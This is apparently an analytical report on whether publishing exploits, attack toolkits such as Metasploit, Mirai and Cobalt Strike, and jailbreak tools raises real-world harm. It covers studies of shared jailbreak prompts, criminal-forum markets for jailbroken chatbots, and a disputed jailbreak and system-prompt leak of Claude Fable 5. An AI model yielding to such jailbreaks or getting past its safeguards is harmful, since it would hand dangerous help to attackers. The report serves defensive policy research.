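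Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared immediate public disclosure with coordinated disclosure. As they explain in LSE Business Review, they analysed 2.4 billion alerts from security systems at 960 firms. Attacks began sooner after immediate disclosure and reached a larger share of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

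*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier analysis of 960 firms, found slightly fewer attacks after immediate disclosure. These results suggest that much of the 15-fold difference in attacks comes from which flaws get public code, rather than from publication itself. Mitra and Ransbotham think attacks ended sooner because immediate disclosure also led defenders to act sooner.

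Kenna and Cyentia found no such speed-up in patching, although they compared code released before the patch with code released after it. Both findings can be true, because a company can block an attack at the edge of its network without patching the flaw the attack exploits. The studies also cover different sets of companies and flaws.

The same number of attacks can cause different amounts of harm, because each alert records an attempt, and an attempt is more likely to succeed on an unprotected computer than on one whose owner has already blocked the attack. Counting attacks over a flaw's whole life avoids mistaking an earlier start for a larger total, but the reasons people had for disclosing a flaw the way they did can still affect the comparison. For example, a researcher may go public because the software maker ignored a private report, and that company's customers would probably have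 been in more danger even without the disclosure.

### Where criminals got their code

Dan Guido, the head of the security firm Trail of Bits, examined exploit code to see whether attackers had copied published code or written their own, which statistics on timing cannot show. He analyzed 18 exploits from the 20 leading crime packs, which are kits that criminals use to infect people's computers. According to Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013), the crucial code in every exploit came from a security researcher, a security firm's blog post or a sophisticated espionage attack.

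This is the most direct evidence that criminals use what others publish. Popularity can explain why researchers and criminals pick the same flaw, but not why a researcher's code turns up in a criminal's kit. The study does not show what the kits' makers would have done without published code to copy. HD Moore, then chief research officer at the security firm Rapid7, said that about five years earlier they had competed to offer exploits that nobody else had. He thought they now copied because they had no economic reason to write their own.

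Guido's findings suggest that many of these criminals would have struggled to go back to writing their own exploits. Most of the exploits in the kits were unreliable and badly written, and Guido said the only good ones were the work of sophisticated espionage groups. The one exploit that worked on every version of Windows at the time came from Duqu, an espionage program, and reached criminals through researchers' published analysis of it.

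The people Dark Reading interviewed still thought publication helped defenders overall. Darren Meyer of the security firm Veracode argued that people often discover the same flaw independently, so keeping it secret would give an attacker who had found it more time to use it. Brian Gorenc, who worked on security research at HP, pointed out that criminals who rely on public code are predictable.

In Guido's study, eight of the 18 exploits worked only on Windows XP, an old version of Windows, and another nine relied on flaws in Java. A company that moved to a newer version of Windows and removed Java from its browsers would have stopped nearly all of them. Guido did not measure how many companies did so, and the kits made money from those that had not. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that criminals copy public code than that defenders gain more from it than criminals do.

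### Faster attacks in recent years

Attackers have become much faster since most of these studies. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimates the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack on it. According to the security company DeepStrike, this average fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023, and to minus seven days in Mandiant's 2026 report, meaning attacks came first. DeepStrike interprets the negative figure as seven days before the patch, while Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* interprets it as seven days before public disclosure.

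A few attacks that start months before disclosure can pull the average below zero even when most attacks start afterward. Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics* cites a more informative figure from the security firm VulnCheck. For 28.96% of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's 2025 data, evidence of attacks dated from the day of the CVE entry or earlier, up from 23.6% in 2024. For the other 71%, the first evidence came later.

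As more attacks begin before disclosure, published exploit code can account for a smaller share of first attacks, although it can still lead to a second wave. Other attacks follow soon after a release. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that honeypots recorded attacks on a flaw in a Fortinet security product within six days of a proof of concept's release. The timing is consistent with attackers copying the published code, but they could also have worked out the exploit themselves.

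Mitra and Ransbotham found that immediate disclosure sped up attacks most in periods when people were reporting many flaws, and suggested that attackers take advantage of overstretched security teams. The CVE list has grown rapidly since 2017, so if this pattern still holds, immediate disclosure probably does more damage now than it did in the years they studied.

### Waiting for the patch

The strongest conclusion about timing is that releasing working exploit code before a patch exists puts users at greater risk than releasing it afterwards. Attackers can use the code while users have no patch to install, and Kenna and Cyentia found no faster patching to offset that risk. The size of the extra risk is uncertain because the 47-day and 98-day figures combine the effects of early code and late patches. Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that attacks also end sooner after immediate disclosure is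 the best evidence that the harm is partly temporary.

Attacks continue long after a patch comes out. In volume 6, attackers typically took about two and a half months after the patch to reach half of the organisations they eventually attacked. Organisations took about a month to patch half of their vulnerable systems, but about five months to patch 80%. Patching speed also depends heavily on the product. In volume 7, organisations needed about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft software, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP software. So when exploit code comes out a day after the patch, most users are still unprotected.

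Delaying the release of exploit code does not keep skilled attackers out because, as Unit 42 notes, a capable engineer can work out an exploit by studying the patch. In Arora and colleagues' data, the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch accompanied the announcement, and 40 days when none did. A delay probably does more to slow attackers who cannot work out an exploit themselves.

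Kenna and Cyentia recommend waiting longer after a patch is released before publishing exploit code. They praise Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, for giving organisations an extra 30 days to install patches before it publishes full details. Their data do not show how long the wait should be, because they only compared code released before the patch with code released after it.

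AI companies fix jailbreaks on their own servers, so there is less reason to wait another month to publish after a jailbreak has stopped working. The case for waiting until the fix is in place applies more directly to jailbreaks, provided the fix also stops simple variations of the attack. For downloaded copies of open-weight models, publishing a jailbreak tool is always like publishing exploit code before the patch.

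## What happened after whole attack tools were released

A single exploit loses most of its value once users patch the flaw it attacks. A toolkit such as Metasploit stays useful longer because its developers keep adding exploits for new flaws, and a person who has learned to use it for one attack can use it for the next. Automated jailbreak tools are like toolkits in this respect. FAR.AI, for example, can add a new technique to its toolkit when an AI company blocks an old one.

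Toolkits also reduce the skill an attack takes. Rich (2013) explains in *Shattered Windows* that Metasploit lets users pair an exploit with a payload, the code that runs after a successful break-in, instead of writing the attack by hand. Its community turns newly published exploits into ready-made modules quickly, sometimes within hours. In 2011 Josh Corman proposed "HD Moore's Law", named after Metasploit's creator, which holds that casual attackers gain power as fast as Metasploit does.

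A jailbreak tool only gets a model to answer, so the closest matches are Metasploit and the intrusion program Cobalt Strike, whose users still have to choose a target and decide what to do once inside. Mirai, which floods websites with traffic, and the ransomware Babuk cause damage directly.

### Metasploit

Metasploit, a free attack tool, came out at the end of 2003. Similar commercial products already existed, but not everyone could afford them. To find out how attackers used Metasploit, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, searched almost four years of records from about 50 honeypot sites in 30 countries. They ran Metasploit's exploits against one of their own honeypots in a laboratory, recorded the traffic, and looked for the same patterns in the records. About 19,000 of the 150,000 groups of similar traffic matched. Many of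 the matches had nothing to do with Metasploit, because other attack programs can leave the same trace.

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier kept only the 700 groups of attacks whose busiest day fell within five days of the matching module's release. Attacks in these groups peaked the day after the release and soon faded. The researchers had expected a slower rise and fall as word spread among unskilled attackers. They concluded that organised people were watching for new modules and immediately trying them on computers all over the world.

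Their filter produced part of that pattern. It discarded every group whose attacks peaked a week or more after the release, so it would have missed a slow spread among unskilled users. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 700, though. If all 19,000 groups had peaked on random days over four years, only about 140 would have peaked in the 11 days around a release. A looser search, which required only that a group's first attack came within two days of a Metasploit release, added 80 groups, whose attacks also came in a burst.

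On the busiest day for one exploit, only about 230 addresses, mostly in Germany and Spain, attacked the honeypots, and they attacked just two of the sites. As in Arora and colleagues' study, the honeypots would have missed anyone using Metasploit against a chosen company. Some of the attacks began before the official release, so a few people already had the exploit.

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier therefore give good evidence that some attackers start using new modules within days. Their study cannot show whether total attacks rose, because they did not compare these exploits with similar ones that never became modules.

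Attackers still use Metasploit more than 20 years after its release. The security firm Recorded Future surveyed servers used to control hacked computers, and its *2025 Year in Review* (2026) ranks Metasploit second among attack tools. Metasploit accounted for over 10% of the servers linked to such tools. Hired testers run some of those servers, and the survey does not separate them from criminals.

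### Mirai

Mirai infects internet-connected devices, such as cameras and home routers, by trying common default passwords. Its operators then order the infected devices, together called a botnet, to flood a target with traffic. Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016, and its source code appeared on the website Hack Forums on 30 September.

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked Mirai until the end of February 2017. They collected 1,028 samples of the malware and traced the servers that controlled it. The servers fell into 33 clusters that shared no infrastructure, which suggests many separate operators, although the researchers could not tie each cluster to a different person. The samples contained 48 different password lists, as people adapted the code to reach more devices.

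Much of this variety appeared after the release. Of the 594 samples from VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, only 24 dated from the eight weeks before the code became public. The other 570 or so came from the four months after. Some of that increase is probably due to Mirai's publicity, which would have led more people to look for it.

By mid-October newer clusters had overtaken the original botnet. On 21 October one of them attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues found no sign that this cluster's operators had developed the malware over time, which suggests they caused one of Mirai's best-known disruptions without improving the code.

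The evidence on total harm is weaker. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims, but their count began three days before the release, so it has no useful baseline. The record-breaking attack on the website Krebs on Security came on 21 September, before the code's release. The botnet already had 200,000 to 300,000 devices that month. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after one variant became able to infect a new type of router, and had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February.

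The number of operators grew much more clearly than the number of infected devices, partly because operators were competing for the same devices. Mirai removes rival malware from the devices it infects. Mirai attacks also targeted 47 of the 484 addresses that issued attack orders.

People who wanted to run a botnet could also use older code. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) lists four earlier leaks of botnet code, starting in 2008. One of these programs, Bashlite, broke into devices in much the same way as Mirai but tried fewer passwords and scanned more slowly. The Mirai release therefore gave people a better version of something they could already get. Joven's count of malware for connected devices rose from 13,281 in 2016 to 80,853 in 2018, and Mirai never made up more than about half of it in any year, so other malware was growing quickly too.

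### Leaked ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. In September 2021 an operator of the Babuk ransomware leaked its source code. The security firm SentinelOne later found nine ransomware families built on that code, according to Global Security Mag's *Hypervisor ransomware*. All nine could attack ESXi, a product that is a valuable target because it runs many virtual computers on one machine.

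SentinelOne argued that the leak helped people who lacked the skill to write working ransomware for Linux systems. That probably describes some of the nine. But SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* also reports overlap between Babuk's code and programs attributed to Conti and REvil, two established criminal groups. These groups could probably have written their own ransomware, so the leak may only have saved them work.

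The nine families emerged between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, at least nine months after the leak. An event study that compared the weeks just before and after the leak would have missed them all. Because the delay was so long, other causes may also have contributed. Joseph Carson of the security company Delinea, quoted in The Record's *Babuk source code leak leads to new ransomware variants*, suggested that several recently disclosed flaws in ESXi might explain why attackers had become more interested in it.

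Babuk was one of several leaks. In the same article, Liska of Recorded Future said the firm had identified 88 "new" ransomware variants in the first four months of 2023, most of them recycled from leaked code. The firm had also found more than 150 "new" groups in 2022, most of which used code stolen from Conti or REvil.

These counts show how widely the code spread, but they are a poor guide to the number of criminals, because groups can rename themselves or reuse another group's name. In 2025 two groups, Skywave and Bjorka, were linked to a supposed comeback called Babuk Locker 2.0 and claimed responsibility for major attacks. Allender and Sirokova (2025), investigating for the security company Rapid7, found people on criminal forums denouncing both as scammers.

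An increase in ransomware families does not necessarily mean more harm. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, the firm's annual summary of the break-ins it investigates, reports that the number of new ransomware families increased in 2025. However, ransomware's share of the malware families found in those investigations fell from 14% to 10%. Akira, the most common ransomware family, appeared in 15% of ransomware cases and shares some code with Conti. Code overlap cannot establish whether Akira's developers needed Conti's code.

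The Babuk leak did help some victims by allowing researchers to release a free decryption tool about two months later, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*. The tool was for Babuk itself, and ransomware families built later from the same code may need different keys.

### Cobalt Strike

A company and the police have tried to stop criminals from using Cobalt Strike, a tool that security teams buy to simulate break-ins. Its main component, Beacon, lets users control a computer they have entered. Criminals use cracked copies, which are older versions altered to work without a licence. Microsoft reports that attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's health service in 2021 and took over more than 80% of its computer system.

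In April 2023, Microsoft began legal and technical action against criminal use of Cobalt Strike, together with Fortra, which sells the tool, and Health-ISAC, a security group for health organisations (*Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*, Microsoft, 2023). A court order let them ask internet providers to take criminals' servers offline. In July 2024, a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency flagged 690 addresses to providers in 27 countries, who took down 593 of them, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

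Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits these efforts with the 80% fall. Fortra has an interest in showing that it has its product under control, but Mandiant also found a steep decline, with Cobalt Strike's Beacon appearing in 28% of its investigations in 2021 and only 2% in 2025.

| Year | Share of Mandiant investigations with Beacon |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% |
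| 2021 | 28% |
| 2022 | 15% |
| 2023 | 10% |
| 2024 | 5% |
| 2025 | 2% |

The biggest drop came in 2022, before the legal action began, so the action cannot explain the whole decline. Whatever caused that drop may also have continued to reduce Beacon's use afterwards. The legal action may still have helped, since the share kept falling rather than levelling off. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) found that police action against criminal servers often had only a temporary effect.

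Recorded Future still linked Cobalt Strike to more than half of the attack-tool servers it found in 2025, down from about two thirds in 2024. Part of that drop came from adding other tools to the count. The firm attributes Cobalt Strike's continued use partly to leaked source code that has been available for years. Figures from Fortra, Recorded Future and Mandiant can differ without any of them being wrong, because Fortra counts only unauthorised copies, Recorded Future includes servers that licensed testers run, and Mandiant covers only the break-ins it investigates.

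Some attackers probably switched to other tools. AdaptixC2, a free framework that does a similar job, entered Recorded Future's top twenty in 2025, and Mandiant found its main component in 5% of ransomware cases. Ransomware crews also used legitimate software, such as remote administration programs, much more often than malware. These figures are consistent with switching but don't prove it, because neither firm's data follow the same criminals from one tool to another. Brute Ratel C4, a paid competitor, has also leaked onto criminal forums, so keeping a product closed and commercial does not guarantee control over it.

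### Public tools in real intrusions

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, mapped which groups of attackers use which public code (The Daily Swig, *Malware cartographers offer their insights*, 2020). He checked 80 open-source projects for code that also appeared in malware from known attackers, then used security companies' reports to add 29 script-based tools. The most widely adopted projects hide a program inside another program's memory or give an attacker remote control of a computer.

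Litvak sorted the attackers by skill. The least skilled copied code they barely understood and often left identifying text in it. Many criminal groups customised public code and built it into their own tools. The most sophisticated users were often state-sponsored, and a public tool could disguise their involvement. A group called Turla used Metasploit for its first break-in because the tool is so widely used that a failed attempt would not reveal who was responsible.

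Turla did not need Metasploit to attack anyone. Litvak thinks criminal groups use public tools mainly to save resources, since they have much less money than governments. A group that would have attacked anyway may therefore attack more often if public tools save it time writing software. None of the studies has measured this saving.

The map covers only attackers whom security companies caught and wrote about. Intezer's *Turning open source against malware* (2020) also found that mentions of open-source attack tools in security companies' reports had risen steadily since 2015, and interpreted this as growing use. The rise could equally come from companies publishing more reports or getting better at recognising public code. The reports also probably undercount use of these tools, because analysts rarely document small pieces of public code buried inside larger malware.

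### Training defenders and detecting shared code

People who publish attack tools say that defenders learn from them, hired testers need up-to-date tools, and newcomers use them to enter an understaffed profession. Critics reply that publication saves attackers the money they would have spent developing their own. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, set out both positions and found very little evidence for either. His map adds evidence that attackers use the tools but does not measure what defenders gained.

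A more specific defence of publication is that shared tools are easier to detect. Researchers at the company Intezer, for example, write detection rules that look for code from a public library. Few legitimate programs contain such code, so a match is a strong warning sign, and the code is harder to disguise than the text inside a program. In June 2020, Intezer used rules based on one library to find tools belonging to the hacking group Lazarus that almost no security product had detected.

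Releasing an attack tool gives defenders a sample to study, but it also lets attackers practise evading detection. Cobalt Strike users, for example, can change how its traffic looks. In 2025, about half of the servers with such custom settings imitated jQuery, a code library found on millions of ordinary websites. Another public program generates random settings to make each server look different. Recorded Future lists the difficulty of detecting and removing Cobalt Strike among the reasons for its popularity, though it also says that open-source tools can be easier to spot.

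How much defenders gain also depends on what they already know. When the source code of the attack toolkit Miasma became public in June 2026, Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz said the release did little for sophisticated defenders, who had already worked out how the malware operated. The Executive Brief's *Miasma's GitHub attack toolkit goes open source, after SafeDep spotted repos Monday* takes his comment from a report in The Register. A smaller company without its own analysts might gain more from the code, if it has someone who can use it.

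The detection argument is strongest for jailbreak tools whose prompts share a recognisable pattern, because an AI company can run the tool, learn the pattern and block it on its own servers. A tool that thoroughly rewrites its prompts on each run would be much harder to block this way, just as random settings make Cobalt Strike harder to detect.

### More attackers, more harm or different tools

| Release or restriction | Did the number of attackers rise? | Did total harm rise? | Did attackers switch tools? |
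|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploit, 2003 | Unknown | Unknown | Some chose it over tools of their own |
| Mirai code, 2016 | Probably | Unclear, because there is no baseline | Possibly, from older botnet code |
| Babuk code, 2021 | Probably, but new names inflate the count | Nobody measured it | Some established groups probably did |
| Cobalt Strike action, from 2023 | No evidence of a fall | No evidence of a fall | Probably, to free and legitimate tools |

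Mirai provides the best evidence that a release can bring in more attackers, because separate servers are stronger evidence of new attackers than new names are. Harm may not have risen in proportion. Finding out would require a count of all traffic-flooding attacks, by any botnet, from well before the release until well after it. Vu and colleagues could detect a fall in total attacks after the 2022 police seizures because they had records of this kind.

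Ransomware would be harder to study because researchers would need to know which victims a group would have attacked without the leaked code. They could start by comparing what the same groups did before and after adopting it. If the groups began attacking Linux systems only afterwards, that would support SentinelOne's argument about skill. A change of software alone would suggest that they had just switched tools.

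A jailbreak release may be harder to contain than the release of Mirai was, because people who jailbreak a model don't use it up. Mirai's operators had to share a limited supply of devices, so each newcomer partly displaced the others. Heavy use of a jailbreak method may, however, get it noticed and blocked sooner.

The other difference is that cracked copies of Cobalt Strike connect to control servers, which Fortra and the police could find and ask providers to shut down. A jailbreak tool can run on its user's own computer without such a server, so once people have downloaded it, the AI company's best chance of stopping them is to recognise the requests the tool sends to its model.

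## How jailbreaks spread online

Researchers studying the supply of jailbreaks have mostly measured prompts that people wrote by hand and shared online. They know much less about how many people use those prompts, and almost nothing about how often people outside laboratories use published automated tools.

### Handwritten prompts in 2023

Shen and colleagues made the first large count of jailbreak prompts shared online. Between December 2022 and December 2023, they collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds from Reddit, Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They classified 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

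The researchers identified jailbreaks mainly by the labels users gave their own posts, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass". On one Reddit forum and one website devoted to jailbreaks, they counted every prompt as a jailbreak. Three people also independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. This shows that people can recognise a jailbreak prompt when they read one, but not that users label their posts correctly.

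Shen and colleagues then grouped the jailbreaks by wording. For each pair of prompts, they counted the character changes needed to turn one into the other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough and used an algorithm to find clusters of linked prompts. They call the 131 clusters "communities", meaning sets of similar texts rather than groups of people. About 90% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts.

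| | Small clusters | Large clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sources reached | 2 | 7 |
| Average number of accounts sharing | 2 | 24 |
| Average time in circulation | 42 days | 208 days |
| Prompts tested on GPT-3.5 | 129 | 55 |
| Average success rate | 64% | 69% |
| Prompts that worked over 95% of the time | 12% | 27% |

Jailbreak prompts from the large clusters worked only slightly better on average than other prompts, so wide circulation was a weak sign that a prompt worked well. The success rates also overstate the prompts' effect, since GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the test questions without a jailbreak. This was partly because the questions covered subjects such as political campaigning and legal advice.

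Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks (632) did so only once, but 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The most active account shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

A typical family of prompts started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later, but one family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord users trying to avoid detection by asking each other not to post prompts publicly. Public collections therefore probably miss some of the prompts that people most want to keep working.

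Reddit and Discord supplied most new jailbreaks until September 2023, when websites began supplying more than 75% of them. Sharing appears to have moved from forums to collection sites, though much of the websites' material had little to do with crime. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) re-examined 2,674 entries marked as jailbreaks in the public version of the dataset, which has more entries than the paper counts. They discarded 1,036 long role-play scenarios, all from the website FlowGPT and most meant to produce sexual content. Only about a third of the entries were universal jailbreaks that a user could combine with any harmful request.

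Shen and colleagues found five jailbreak prompts that worked over 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one of which had stayed online for more than 240 days. This often-quoted figure measures how long people could find the prompt, not how long it worked, because the researchers tested it only on versions of the models from March 2023. Most of the prompts they tested failed against the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023.

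The study covers only places its researchers chose in advance. To find Discord servers, for example, they checked the 20 largest that a public directory listed under "ChatGPT". They did not search criminal forums or private chats, and they deliberately left out prompts made by automated tools. They noted that such tools often start from prompts already in circulation, so publicly shared prompts can become inputs to the tools.

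### How easily people write their own jailbreaks

An attacker who can write a jailbreak unaided gains less from a released tool. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people from varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks by hand. Participants often succeeded, even those who knew little about language models. This fits with the many user accounts that posted only one jailbreak each in 2023.

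The result applies to the chatbots of that time. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol even with their toolkit, so an untrained volunteer would probably struggle against those two. Yu and colleagues used what they learned from the volunteers to build an AI assistant that automates writing jailbreaks.

Copying somebody else's jailbreak prompt often failed even in 2023. *Do Anything Now* and *MasterKey* (2023) both tested existing prompts on GPT-3.5, but the average success rate was lower in *MasterKey*, at 21%. The two studies used different prompts and questions, so the gap does not show that either is wrong. The prompts in *MasterKey* worked less than 1% of the time on Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, partly because people had written many of them for ChatGPT.

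### Jailbreaks in chat logs

Records of real conversations are better evidence of use than posts, but AI companies rarely share these records. Piet and colleagues wanted to follow jailbreaks over ten months of 2023 and had to simulate most of the data. They took 76 prompts from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and drew ten a day at random. Half the draws favoured prompts with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. This produced 3,000 of the dataset's 3,900 jailbreaks. The dataset is useful for testing detectors, but it cannot show how often anyone used a jailbreak, because the researchers assumed that use follows votes.

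Handwritten jailbreaks seem to have changed slowly. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. If people had kept inventing entirely new kinds, the detector would probably have failed much sooner.

Piet and colleagues also found real jailbreaks by accident. They took about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a chatbot, as examples of harmless use. They then ran the prompts through another model, inspected the 1,200 that drew a toxic answer, and found 54 jailbreaks, or about 0.3% of all the prompts. The true share was probably higher, since this check would have missed any jailbreak that failed on the second model.

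A much larger study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), found a much higher share, classing about 5% of 2.2 million conversations from six datasets as attempted or successful jailbreaks. It counted every conversation in which an automated scorer rated the user's messages as toxic. This rule counts swearing at a chatbot as a jailbreak attempt but misses polite messages that trick it into writing malware. Two of the datasets also came from events at the hacker convention DEF CON, where participants were trying to break models.

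Creo and colleagues found that the jailbreak attempts they studied were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, and that users' messages in WildChat did not become more complex over time. They conclude that ordinary users have reached a natural limit on the complexity of their attacks, and warn that researchers could push attacks past it by publishing sophisticated ones for others to copy. This is a reasonable argument for caution about releasing tools, but the data do not test it, because the complexity scores describe broad patterns across millions of messages and a few hundred prompts made by a tool would not noticeably change them.

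There is some direct evidence that users copy prompts. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), a system for searching chat logs, found 503 WildChat conversations in which the model first refused and later produced harmful content. Many began with the same words, which suggests that users pasted a shared prompt.

Nobody appears to have published a similar count for automated tools. Piet and colleagues left out two well-known kinds of automated attack, saying these are less common, expensive to run and hard for non-experts to use. They may well be right, but they cite other papers for this rather than measuring it. Tools have also become easier to use since 2023, and many now write fluent text that looks much like a handwritten prompt.

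The closest thing to a count of jailbreak methods comes from *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which sorted conversations from a contest in which people tried to jailbreak models. The paper used a separate category for attacks that relied mainly on ready-made, machine-optimised text. Personas and fictional scenarios, which are common in handwritten jailbreaks, appeared in 51% of the conversations, even though the rules allowed automated attacks. Criminals may choose different methods from contestants because they have no time limit and more reason to avoid notice.

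An AI company could do the same sorting with its own logs. It could record the prompts that a released tool produces, then search the logs for similar prompts from before and after the release, much as Ramirez-Silva and Dacier did with Metasploit.

### Criminal forums and Telegram

The most thorough academic study of criminal forums is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which draws on the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts. Its researchers searched for threads that mentioned AI and started after ChatGPT's release. They found 97,895 threads up to December 2025, and 175,290 after extending the period to July 2026. They closely read about 3,200 threads from the first sample, and one researcher read over 20,000 more discussions.

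Forum users showed great interest in jailbroken chatbots, but there was very little sign that anyone had used one successfully. Most threads about chatbots sold for crime were requests for free access, speculation about the future, and complaints that the products could not write working code without expert help. From late 2024, users also complained that jailbreaks for the leading models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. In the first half of 2026, jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, and the methods had become more elaborate.

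Successful criminals have reason to keep quiet, which could explain the lack of success stories. The researchers argue that anyone who could demonstrate a working method would gain customers and status, so some evidence should have surfaced. The forums did contain such evidence for other uses of AI, including mass-produced websites and romance scams. But anyone can join these forums, so the study cannot rule out heavier use in closed groups.

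Security companies can see into some of those closed groups, but they publish less about how they choose and count their material, and they sell protection against the threats they describe. *Threat Zone 2026*, a report by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, analysed more than 7,400 posts from underground forums and Telegram channels. The posts mention AI models and tools of any kind, so the figure is not a count of jailbreaks.

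BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) reports that AI-powered attacks came up only in isolated posts before 2025, and that at least seven forums now have threads about them. The Cambridge archive contains plenty of earlier discussion, including advertisements for criminal chatbots from 2023. The two sources may cover different forums. BI.ZONE would also have found more posts from 2025 onward if it began looking harder that year.

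Another security company, Bitsight, searched forums, Telegram, direct messages and GitHub from July 2025 to July 2026. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens describes much of the early material as unverified and often useless, and reports that people were still advertising a ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023. She also describes users who had moved from fixed prompts to repeatable procedures that retry failed attempts and test several models. This is the clearest report of automation among people who may be criminals, but she gives no count of these users and does not establish whether they downloaded published tools or built their own.

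Security companies' totals vary widely. Flashpoint reports more than 22 million posts that discuss or advertise AI for criminal purposes. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) says this figure covers the first six months of 2026. It is about 3,000 times BI.ZONE's total, and the difference must come mostly from where the companies looked and what they counted. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* lists Telegram as the main source of advertisements for AI services in October 2026. Sellers can post the same advertisement in many Telegram channels, so a count of posts could greatly exceed the number of products.

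The number of products can overstate the number of separate systems. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* describes an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, who examined 212 malicious AI services and found only eight systems behind them. WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, closed in August 2023, but sellers still use its name. Rapid7 found that the newer products with that name share no code with the original and often just pass requests to a commercial model.

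ReliaQuest describes a market for jailbreak prompts, discounted accounts on ordinary AI services, lists of uncensored models and help with building deepfake software. A rise in posts about criminal AI could come from any of these.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The next day, a Russian-speaking user of the forum ReHub claimed to have bypassed the model's restrictions on computer security, according to ZeroFox's *Flash Report*, which covers online discussion up to 16 June. The user posted a demonstration and a file containing the jailbreak. On another forum, someone asked whether anybody had tested a jailbreak on the new models.

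ZeroFox found no offers of a Fable 5 jailbreak on Telegram, although one seller there claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every other major model. It did find at least one forum user offering a Fable 5 jailbreak within a day of the launch. ZeroFox notes that it cannot always verify such claims, and its evidence does not show that the jailbreak worked.

The best-known claim came from Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous user famous for jailbreaking new models. Pliny announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated" and said that a method using several AI agents had extracted useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. As evidence, Pliny posted screenshots and the alleged system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model. Anthropic had not confirmed that the prompt was genuine, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5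 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. Its reply, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, made several separate points:

- Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. The safeguard classifiers that guard against the worst risks run separately and were still working.
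- Fable 5 had not written some of the answers. When a request touches on a sensitive area, the system hands it to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.
- The answers that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information that was already public.
- A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

Pliny and Anthropic disagree partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Under a broad definition, talking a model out of a refusal can be enough. Anthropic reserved the word for methods that also beat the classifiers and give real help with something dangerous. Pliny could be right under the broad definition even if, as Anthropic said, the result was harmless.

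The other points are questions of fact that screenshots cannot settle. A screenshot may not show which model wrote an answer, and a reader without training in chemistry cannot judge whether the answer would help anyone. Anthropic can check its logs to see which model replied, but it has a strong commercial interest in the outcome. An outside tester could settle these questions by repeating the method on an account whose records show which model replied, trying it on a range of harmful requests, and asking experts to compare the answers with what a web search or a weaker model provides.

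A separate report of a jailbreak led the US government to order Anthropic on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and the company responded by disabling the model for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that the method had uncovered a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that nobody had yet shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result. That claim covers only jailbreaks that people chose to disclose, and someone with a valuable private jailbreak would have no reason to disclose it.

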